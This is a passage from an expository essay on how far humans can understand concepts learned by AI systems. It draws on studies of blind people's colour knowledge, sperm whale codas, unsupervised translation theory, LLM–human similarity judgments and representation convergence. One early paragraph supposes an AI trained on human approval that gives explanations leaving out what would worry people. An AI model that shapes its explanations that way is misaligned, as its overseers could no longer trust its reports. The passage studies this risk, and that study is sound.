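He concedes that he may have missed a better arrangement, and that the analogy applies only to an AI that exceeds us about as much as we exceed ants. He thinks many researchers have a more modest system in mind. His memoirs also exclude any enhancement of the ants' minds.

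One reply is that a helpful AI would explain its options and let people choose. Conitzer tests a version of this in a memoir where humans may only give the ants information. The humans can convey where food and predators are, but never what an infectious disease is. People have advantages over ants, such as language and schooling, and Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that human understanding could keep growing with some help from AI. But the reply then works only if nothing important is permanently beyond our understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

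The reply is stronger if people can choose well without understanding everything. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation without following the biochemistry, because she understands the risk of dying and how long she will be in pain. Similarly, people could reject their own equivalent of the anteater farm once the AI told them that it meant breeding something that kills them. Explanation can work whenever people already have concepts for the features of an option that matter to them, which is probably true of many options that no person would have invented.

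However, the AI would have to decide which features to mention. It might be choosing among millions of plans, each with thousands of consequences, and it would have to narrow down both before explaining anything. To do that well, it would need to know what people would care about in situations they had never considered, so it would already need a good translation of their goals. Training it to give explanations that people approve of could make matters worse, since people may approve of an explanation because it leaves out whatever would have worried them. People could ask further questions, but only about features they could think of. The four-year-old could ask which glass was taller, and get a truthful answer, without asking which one held more.

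## Studies of people and animals with different senses

Blindness from birth is a useful natural experiment because one side lacks a sense but both sides speak the same language. The difference is permanent, unlike a child's confusion of volume and height, and people born blind still have to talk about colours with people who see them. Sperm whales perceive much of their surroundings by sonar and share no language with us. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how far a shared language can make up for a difference in senses.

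### A blind child's "look" and "see"

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could teach a blind person what light and colour are. He thought such a person might learn the sentence "marigolds are yellow" and take yellow to be a texture.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman examined this kind of claim in *Language and Experience* (1985), largely by studying a blind girl called Kelli. When they told her to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. She tapped a table when they said she could touch it but not look at it, and felt it all over when they said she could look. Kelli understood "look" to mean exploring something with her hands, and she distinguished this from merely touching it.

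But she didn't assume that everyone looked with their hands. At four, she knew that only eyes can detect colour, and that physical things have colours while thoughts don't. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that she could also say that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

Kelli and a sighted child each used "look" for getting to know an object through her main sense, so the word had the same role for both, though not quite the same meaning. Cappelen and Dever would call this bridging. A machine with radar could use "look" in a similar way, and most conversations with it about looking would go smoothly.

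Blind adults understand visual verbs in detail. Like sighted adults, they judge that staring is intense and long while peeking is brief, and that a flash is brighter than a glow. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compares the two groups' brain activity as they listened to words such as "sparkle", and reports no especially large differences anywhere in the cortex. The paper concludes that the brain stores these concepts in an abstract form that is preserved in blind people. Colour may be an exception, since some earlier experiments found that colour words produced responses in the visual areas of sighted people but not of blind people.

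### What blind adults know about animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people took part online. The researchers chose animals because each kind has a typical size, shape, texture and colour that changes little over time. Participants read the animals' names in print or Braille, put them in order of size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the animal with the most unusual shape from groups of three, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

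The table compares the two groups' piles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups sorted in the same pattern, and 0 would mean that their patterns were unrelated. The last column is an index of how easily sighted people put each feature into words. It is higher when they use few words and choose the same ones.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
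|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

When tested on what animals look like, blind people did worst on colour. They should have done best on it if they had learned about animals' appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues infer that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but nobody can work out in the same way that swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

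The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30% said the same of elephants, as one might expect of a typical land mammal. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich was the odd one out in shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, and most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

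A defender of Locke could instead argue that blind people know roundness by touch, so "round" means as much to them as to anyone, whereas "white" connects with nothing they have experienced. Kim and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out this explanation. They also suspect that animals are a hard case, because people in industrial societies know little about them.

Blind and sighted participants agreed more about broad categories than about differences within them. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compares the gestures and descriptions that blind and sighted people produce for various words. It also reports much shared knowledge, with differences in fine detail, especially for animals. A shared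 language evidently conveys the broad structure of what other people perceive but leaves gaps, which both sides may miss until a question depends on the missing detail.

### Knowing a colour and knowing why

Someone who answers a question about colour correctly may still have only a shallow understanding of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, such as yellow for bananas, but did not use colour when sorting them.

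Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues (2019), in *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults for the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and manufactured ones, such as cars, and how likely two examples of each were to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know the usual colour, but they judged its consistency just as the sighted participants did, thinking that two bananas would probably match and two cars might well not. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind and sighted adults also expected two stop signs to match, because a stop sign's colour has a function.

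*How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (Indiana Public Media, 2022) describes a blind participant who thought that polar bears were black, explaining that black would absorb heat and keep them warm. The answer was wrong, but it relied on a correct belief about dark surfaces. The researchers also described imaginary objects that an explorer might find on a remote island, and asked whether others of the same type would have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants again reasoned alike, although they could not have memorised the answers.

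In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from being colourful, and by about the same margin. When asked for their reasons, sighted people tended to mention a book they owned, while a blind participant explained that "colors grab a kid's attention".

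Blind and sighted participants agreed well but not completely. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. On the finer question of how much the two objects in each pair differed, the correlation was 0.51 between blind and sighted groups and 0.86 between two sighted groups.

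These results reverse the situation at the power station. The operators knew the fact that rising G predicts failure and lacked the reason, whereas the person who got polar bears wrong lacked the fact and understood the kind of reason that would explain it. People can evidently discuss the causes and purposes of something they can't perceive. (What it is like to see yellow is a separate matter, as with Nagel's bat.)

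Engineers who want to understand G are in a similar position to a blind person learning about colour. The colour studies suggest that hearing what makes G rise, what follows from it and which machines tend to have it would teach them more than memorising thousands of readings. These explanations help only if G has causes and effects the engineers already understand. If G is an arbitrary pattern across ten thousand frequencies, it may be more like the whiteness of swans and sheep, which people who can't perceive it have to take on trust.

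Blind people also have advantages that the engineers lack. They hear colour words all their lives from a community of speakers who can correct one another. They have the same kind of body as those speakers, live in the same society and want many of the same things. The participant who explained the fairy-tale book had to know what children enjoy and what publishers hope to achieve, neither of which has much to do with vision. So two people can understand each other even if one lacks a sense, when they share nearly everything else. The studies can't show how much less they could share and still understand each other.

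### What sperm whales' clicks contain

Humans and whales share neither a language nor a society. Sandis doubts that AI will translate animals' speech, and thinks that animals may have concepts that humans lack. Sonar is an obvious possible source of such concepts.

Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas, most of them under two seconds long, when they socialise or between deep dives for food. Earlier researchers had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan of about 400 whales into 21 types. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, re-examined 8,719 of the clan's codas, which came from at least 60 whales off Dominica between 2005 and 2018. Several of the researchers belong to Project CETI, a group that is trying to decipher sperm whale communication. They found that four features account for most of the variation:

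- *Rhythm* is the pattern of gaps between clicks, whatever the coda's total length. There are 18 rhythms.
- *Tempo* is the total length, which clusters around five values.
- *Rubato*, a term from music, is a gradual lengthening or shortening over a series of codas.
- *Ornamentation* is an extra click at the end, which occurs in 4% of codas.

The whales seem to notice these features. When two whales click at the same time, the lengths of their codas differ by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that don't overlap. Ornaments are more common at the beginning and end of a whale's series of codas. After an ornamented coda, the other whale is more likely to join in, pause or stop.

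If whales could combine all the features freely, with rubato counted as rising, falling or absent, they would have 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 different codas. Choosing among 540 equally likely signals conveys about nine bits, twice as much as choosing among 21. In practice, they frequently use at least 143 combinations. The sound of the clicks may have further structure. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, report that codas differ in which frequencies are strongest, much as human vowels do. They argue that these patterns fall into distinct classes, combine freely with the timing features and are not a side effect of the whale's movement.

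Much less is known about what codas mean. Some carry information about the caller's identity, but Sharma and colleagues did not study this question, and they played no sounds back to the whales. The "context" in their title refers to the surrounding codas, not to whether the whales were diving, resting or looking for a calf. The number of different signals limits what whales could convey, but it is little evidence of what they do convey. An English speaker can say "hello" at many speeds and pitches without meaning something different each time. Rubato might express something important, or it might mainly help two whales keep time with each other.

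A honeybee that has found food performs a dance whose direction and duration indicate to other bees where the food is. People can read the dance too. Bees are less like us than whales are, but a biologist can check what a dance means by walking to the flowers. An animal's similarity to us seems to matter less here than whether an observer can match its signals to something in the world.

Playing codas to whales and watching how they respond would supply some of this evidence. It would also give researchers what Goldreich and colleagues call sensing, an indication of whether a guess about the code is working. Sharma and colleagues think such experiments are necessary for establishing meaning, but warn that researchers first need to understand the structure well enough to design the test sounds, and that the experiments could have lasting effects on a vulnerable population. Such experiments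 are easier with an AI, because engineers can repeat them on a copy as often as they like.

### Translation without a dictionary

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which whale codas could be translated from recordings alone, even though whales and people don't talk about all the same things. Programs can already translate between English and French with little or no *parallel text*, meaning passages that say the same thing in both languages, but speakers of those languages talk about much the same things.

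They define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both English and whale, would give. When English has no suitable words, she might have to say "(something about echolocation)". Their method is to consider a large family of possible translators and apply each one to all the recorded messages. A language model, perhaps with a description of whale life as a prompt, rates how plausible the resulting English is as something a whale might say. The method then selects the translator whose output is most plausible overall. If ρ(y) is the plausibility of an English text y, and f(x) is the translation of a message x, it picks the f that maximises

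ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

This can work because a mistake in one message tends to make others implausible. Suppose a translator translates the whales' word for "reef" as "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds fine. But a later message becomes "At the basin, there were a lot of sea turtles", and turtles don't live that deep. GPT-3 assigned the whole mistranslated passage about a thousandth of the probability of the correct one. The translator could avoid this by changing "turtles" as well, but that would cause oddities elsewhere.

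Goldwasser and colleagues use Welsh to illustrate how structure can reveal meaning. An English speaker knows these facts: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (tiny crustaceans). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, which matches only "sharks" in the English facts. "Eog" is the other word that appears with "siarc", so it must mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

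The puzzle would be harder if the English speaker also knew that orcas eat orcas, orcas eat tuna and tuna eat squid. "Siarc" could then mean either shark or orca. A fourth Welsh sentence, in which "bennog" ate something, would resolve the ambiguity if the English speaker's list included nothing about what squid eat. Each additional fact about a thing makes it harder to confuse with something else, so richer languages are easier to translate.

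The theory makes this precise for randomly generated networks of facts. Let n be the number of things the English speaker knows about and r the number that the other language mentions. Let d be the average number of facts about each thing, m the number of messages recorded, and α the amount of common ground, from 0 (the two sets of facts are unrelated) to 1 (they agree completely about the things both cover). With at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated messages is at most a constant times

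log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

More recordings shrink the second term towards zero but don't affect the first, which represents ambiguities like the one between sharks and orcas. Only more facts per thing or more common ground will reduce the first term. If the common ground halves, the language needs four times as many facts per thing to compensate.

A second model relies on the fact that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense for any speaker. It assumes nothing about the structure of the other language. A wrong translator will eventually turn a sensible message into nonsense. The error again falls as the language gets richer and as the amount of shared nonsense grows, and simple translators are easier to identify than complicated ones.

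Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages. In the first test, the program had to match nine things in one language to nine of the ten in another, with about five facts for each. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this. The researchers varied the common ground, the number of messages and the size of the source language, and the program translated larger languages more accurately. The second test used a language of 100,000 possible texts and varied the proportion of nonsense. Both tests supported the theorems. But the researchers built the languages to satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so the tests don't show whether whale codas satisfy them. The theorems also don't account for the computing time needed to find the best translator, which could be enormous.

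Humans and whales probably have some common ground. GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" a probability over a thousand times higher than the same sentence with "father", and whale calves nurse from their mothers just as cow calves do. Whales breathe air, raise their young and live in groups, so communicating with them successfully would be weak evidence that we could communicate with a mind that does none of these things. An AI that had learned only from radar might share some knowledge of physics with us, such as the fact that nothing is in two places at once, but very little else.

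The main theorems also assume that one of the candidate translators is correct and never gives two different messages the same translation, so they exclude alien content. An extension allows some loss of meaning, as when the mermaid gives the same vague translation for many remarks about sonar, but no translator can supply words that English lacks.

The method is also biased towards translations that sound plausible to a model of human writing. Suppose Cappelen and Dever's data-mining system reported the factor that links hospital patients, migratory birds and the weather. An accurate translation would sound absurd, so the method might select a wrong one that sounds sensible. The human simulator in the SmartVault has the same bias, since it reports what people would believe.

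Goldwasser and colleagues raise the related worry that two beings might converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. More conversation of the same kind might never reveal the fault, but an experiment could. If a translator renders a coda as "let's dive", for example, researchers can play that coda to resting whales and see whether they dive.

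## Comparisons of human and machine concepts

Researchers can ask a language model whether one smell, colour or musical note is more like a second or a third, repeat such questions as often as they want, and compare the answers with those of people who have smelled, seen or heard the same things. They can play codas to a resting whale, but they can't ask it to compare them in this way. Nearly all the machines compared with people so far learned from human text, photographs or labels, so the results are weaker evidence about a mind that formed without such material.

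### Comparing concepts without a dictionary

The method needs items that both sides have met, but no shared words. Researchers collect a similarity rating for every pair of items from each side, then check whether the two sets of ratings follow the same pattern. These invented ratings, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), compare a steel spoon, a wooden spoon and a coin:

| Who rates | Steel spoon and wooden spoon | Steel spoon and coin | Wooden spoon and coin |
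|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Language model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Metal-detecting system | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row has an average of 0.4. People's ratings differ from that average by 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, and the language model's by 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the results gives 0.10 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.16. To get the correlation, r, we divide by the square root of the two rows' summed squares:

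r = 0.16 / √(0.38 × 0.08) ≈ 0.92

The language model uses a narrower range of numbers than people do, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only how closely the patterns match. The metal-detecting system has a correlation of −0.40 with people because it groups the steel spoon with the coin. This isn't a mistake, since the system sorts by material, while people sort spoons mostly by what they are for.

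Three pairs are too few for a real study, since a high correlation could easily be luck. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and 25 items give 300. Researchers can test a machine that can't give ratings by recording its activations for each item and calculating how far apart they are. People disagree with one another, so the machine's score should be compared with how well they match each other, as it can hardly be expected to match them better than that.

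### What text conveys about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) introduce their experiment with a story about an expedition to a distant planet whose inhabitants are long gone. The expedition has only a huge archive of the inhabitants' writing, and must work out what it can from that about what they perceived. A model trained only on human text is in much the same position with respect to human perception.

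Researchers asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the similarity of pairs of sensory items ten times per pair, then compared the average ratings with human data. The models received descriptions of the items, such as colour codes, instead of the items themselves. The table gives the best model's correlation with the human data for each sense.

| Sense | Items | Best correlation with people |
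|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

On both consonants and pitch, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so its figure for consonants is better than it looks. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters in half, the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46 on consonants, compared with 0.90 on pitch.

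The models also reproduced some of the finer structure. Two notes usually sound less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear notes exactly an octave apart as especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also rose at the octave. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings to place similar colours close together, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel.

Some of these results could have less impressive explanations. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. Four of the six data sets came from published research that may have been in the models' training data, although the pitch and consonant data were new. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, so a model could predict the colour ratings fairly well by comparing those numbers.

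The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by arithmetic. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and had it choose a name for each from a list of 15, first in English and then in Russian. In Russian, it chose *goluboy* most often for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers chose *goluboy* most often for 26 and *siniy* for 29. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must have come from the words. GPT-4 had evidently learned how a community divides the colours it sees, though not exactly where the boundaries lie. In English, it chose turquoise most often for 46 colours, three times as many as people did.

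*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered far more words and found clearer gaps. It used about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities that don't directly involve the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measure how strongly people experience it through a given sense, and five measure how much they act on it with a given part of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rated the same words. The models at first responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

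Xu and colleagues then checked, for each model and each scale, whether the model agreed with an individual person less well than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 cases on the non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. The six sensory and movement cases were all GPT-4's. However, GPT-4 matched people's average ratings better for touch (0.76), a sensory scale, than for excitement (0.64), a non-bodily one. The models did worst overall on the movement scales. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom describe how their bodies move, or because such knowledge depends more on having a body.

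Qiu (2025) draws the more optimistic conclusion that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, citing a close match with people's judgments and with patterns of brain activity. Both conclusions could be right, since a model could learn the general arrangement of human concepts from text and still be poor at identifying which things people mostly smell or kick.

### Whether images help

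If missing senses cause the gaps, adding a sense should narrow them. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale was tied to vision in people's ratings. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision. The strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

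GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in ways other than vision, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to show whether vision made the difference. GPT-4 nearly closed GPT-3.5's gap on taste, which is almost unrelated to vision in the human ratings. In Marjieh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's advantage over the average of the older models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch and taste (0.16 each). They attribute this advantage to richer text.

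In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on human ratings of how people experience various words, rather than adding a new sense. They then compared all the distances between words in the model's ratings with those in people's. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers. Training only on sensory ratings also improved its ratings for movement.

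But training in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings, and didn't improve them at all on 5 of the 11 scales. The successful training seems to have taught the model largely how to put a number on an experience. That is useful for predicting what people will notice. But the model may not use the same knowledge in a conversation about something else, since there is evidence that models often don't.

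### Knowing a feature and using it

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They repeated an experiment in which people had read 296 German abstract nouns, such as "justice", and listed whatever came to mind. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models received English translations of 293 of the nouns. The researchers sorted every answer into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. They compared how often each category came up for each noun in people's answers and in the models' answers.

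No model's correlation with people was higher than 0.37, whereas the estimated correlation between two separate groups of people is about 0.97. The models relied much more on word associations and mentioned feelings much less than people did. A second experiment with different nouns and categories gave almost the same result (0.33 for the best models, 0.91 for people). Larger models did not do reliably better. Another language model sorted the answers, which could have biased the results, but the scores barely changed when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models.

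Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the same models directly how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to emotion, colour, morality and 11 other things. The best model reached 0.76, close to the human figure of 0.89. On this task, larger models did do better. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports that larger models rate sensory experience more like people do.

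So a model can correctly report that people connect a word with a feeling, yet leave the feeling out when it describes the word unprompted. Training may partly explain this, because developers train chatbots to give tidy, informative answers. A person writing a dictionary entry for "art" wouldn't mention a favourite concert either. The experiment can't show whether the model thinks differently from people or only answers differently. But the direct ratings alone would have greatly overstated how alike people and models are.

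Similarity judgments have the same weakness, because they contain no information about goals unless somebody includes goals in the questions. A pest controller and a conservationist might agree completely on which beetles resemble which, although one wants to kill them and the other wants to save them. The power station's operators and its monitoring AI might group the turbines in the same way, and the operators still wouldn't know what the AI was trying to achieve.

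### Whether different networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If this were true in general, communication with unfamiliar minds would be much easier, because even a radar-based AI would end up with much the same model of the world as everyone else. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as evidence of convergence, which natural latents would help to explain.

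In the standard test, researchers show a vision network a set of pictures, give a language model the captions, and compare the distances between the pictures' activations with those between the captions' activations. Huh and colleagues found that the two sets of distances matched more closely as the models became more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger networks can get better scores without being more alike. One is width. A larger network usually represents each item with a longer list of numbers, and two long lists offer more chances for patterns to line up by accident. If the two networks' activations were completely independent, with d₁ and d₂ numbers per item and n items, one standard measure of their overlap would still average

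d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

when it ought to be zero. The other is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers try every combination and report the best score. With 30 layers in one network and 40 in the other, that makes 1,200 attempts, and the best of 1,200 attempts will look good even if none of them means anything.

Their remedy is to find out how high the score would be by luck:

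1. Shuffle the captions so that the pictures no longer have the right ones.
2. Calculate the score again, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Repeat this many times and find the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Treat that level as the new zero and rescale, so that a perfect match still scores 1.

If the original score was 0.40 and the level from shuffling was 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

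Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They conclude that most of the apparent overall convergence came from the size of the networks.

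One form of agreement survived the correction. For each picture, Gröger and colleagues found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and counted how many matched. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1% (10 out of 1,023), whatever the size of the networks. The measured overlap still rose with capability, and the correlation stayed near 0.85. Videos and their descriptions gave a similar result when the video network was large enough. But the distances to the neighbours did not match between networks. The researchers therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

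They describe this as a refinement of the original idea, since matching overall maps would imply matching neighbourhoods. For communication, this is like having two thesauruses that group the same synonyms but arrange the groups in different orders. A person who learned what one of the machine's concepts covered could probably guess which cases were close to it, but would have much less idea how it related to distant concepts, which could make a long chain of reasons harder to follow.

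*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to the original hypothesis. Even real convergence would not show that the networks had found a single underlying reality, because two patterns of activations can match without representing the same thing. This objection applies the beetle problem to activations. The paper calls for tests of how a network uses a representation in a task.

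### Agreement among machines and agreement with people

Even if all networks converged on the same concepts, people might not be able to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models trained separately could learn the same distinction even though no human concept comes close to it. Evidence that people can grasp a distinction is therefore needed in addition to evidence that machines share it.

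Chlapanis and colleagues' free-listing experiment is a mild example. Models from different companies gave answers that were much closer to one another's than to people's. An engineer who compared two models' accounts of "justice" would have found that they agreed closely, and might have taken this as a sign that both understood the word as people do.

The pictures and captions in Gröger and colleagues' test also came from people. People photograph what interests them and caption it in the words they have, so a vision network and a language model could agree because both learned from human choices about what deserves attention. To separate the influence of those choices from that of the world itself, researchers would need networks trained on recordings nobody selected or described, such as raw radar or continuous vibration. If those networks also agreed with language models about near neighbours,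 that would be much stronger evidence that different kinds of mind group things the same way.

### Matching concepts when nothing is paired

All these comparisons depend on knowing which picture belongs to which caption, or at least that both sides rated the same tone. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the *embedding spaces* of different models without any such paired data. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a whole text or picture. In an embedding space, items that the model treats as similar are close together.

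The spoons and the coin show how such a translation is possible. Suppose someone removes the names from the language model's row, leaving three unlabelled items and the similarities between them. There are six ways to match those items with people's steel spoon, wooden spoon and coin. The correct match gives a correlation of 0.92, and the next best, which swaps the two spoons, gives 0.80. So a person who chose the best fit would identify all three items correctly from the similarities alone.

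The same procedure fails badly with the metal-detecting system. The correct matching has a correlation of −0.40, but a wrong one, which pairs the system's wooden spoon with people's coin, reaches 0.99. This happens because people and the system each group two items together and leave one out, and the person can't tell from the numbers that the item left out is different in each case. The high correlation would lead the person to trust the wrong matching.

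More items would make accidental fits of this kind much rarer, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory of whale translation. But that theory also requires common ground, and two models trained on human writing share plenty of it. Jha and colleagues' result is therefore encouraging for translation between machines trained on similar data. For a machine with a sense unlike ours, it would be safer to have at least a few paired observations, such as the signal each time an object crosses the gate, since even one labelled coin would have ruled out the false dictionary.

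### Maps of smell

Smell is a good test of these methods because people can smell odors but describe them poorly, and machines can get information about odors from several sources, including words, chemical structure and sensors.

Language models seem to have learned only a limited amount about smell from text. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) asked 21 versions of current models 1,010 questions about smell, including whether a substance smells at all, which of two is more pleasant, and how similar two mixtures are. The best model answered 64.4% correctly. The researchers asked each question twice, once with the chemicals' ordinary names and once with a notation for their molecular structure. Every model did better with the names, by about 7 percentage points on average. Models reasoning from chemistry should have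 done at least as well with the structures, so these models were probably recalling what people have written about the named substances.

Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) used the similarity method directly in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity of all 12,720 pairs of 160 odour names. Their human data came from a 1985 study in which more than 100 people sniffed a range of substances and scored each against 146 descriptions. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human data was 0.332, far below the figures for pitch and colour. The model did much better at broad groups. On a map of 75 essential oils made from its ratings, lemon, sweet orange and grapefruit lay close together, as did rose, jasmine and ylang-ylang. The model may have learned these groupings from perfume descriptions, much as adults blind from birth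 learn about colours from conversation.

A map like this shows how people write about smells, which is not necessarily how they perceive them. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) compares the chemical make-up of natural mixtures with their "perceptual" similarity, but it derives that similarity from a language model's descriptions instead of human judgments. Agreement between the chemistry and the descriptions would be interesting, but it would not show agreement with human perception. Given the figure of 0.332, the descriptions may not be a close substitute for human judgments.

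Other researchers train networks on molecular structure instead of words. Makri and colleagues report that the best known of these systems, the Principal Odor Map, has reached human-level proficiency at describing smells and covers 500,000 possible scent molecules. A network that has never smelled anything can therefore place a new molecule among human smells, and people can name what it finds because its task was to predict human descriptions. As with the radar system that recognised gestures, its success can't show what other distinctions the input would support.

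Instruments not trained to imitate a nose would be more informative. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway. An ordinary mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by the weights of their fragments, can't tell the two apart, so they would occupy the same point on its map. It would easily detect argon, which has no smell. Its map would therefore miss a difference that people can smell and include one that they can't, so a low correlation with human judgments would be no surprise. Yet chemists can name every distinction the instrument makes, because they have a theory of what it measures. Poor agreement on similarity doesn't have to mean that translation is impossible, because the two sides may be using different concepts that people already have.

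The difficult case is a network that learns its own groupings from an instrument's readings. These could come from an electronic nose or from pressure sensors in a robot's fingertips. Harada and colleagues mention several attempts to predict human smell ratings from electronic noses and mass spectra, but training a system to predict human ratings steers it back towards human categories. In a better experiment, the network would group, say, a thousand unlabelled coffee samples, and researchers would then look for groups whose members taste and smell no more alike to people than any other samples do.

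Chemists could examine each such group for a shared property. They might find that one group contained beans from a damp warehouse, in which case the network had detected something people could already name but couldn't smell. In another group, they might find only that hundreds of compounds were each present in slightly unusual amounts, with no simpler rule. People could name that group, but they would have to learn to apply the name from examples, using the network's readings.

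## Experiments in teaching people what machines have learned

People could learn to recognise the second group of coffees only from examples, with nobody to tell them what the examples had in common. Four chess grandmasters have tried to learn in a similar way from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games.

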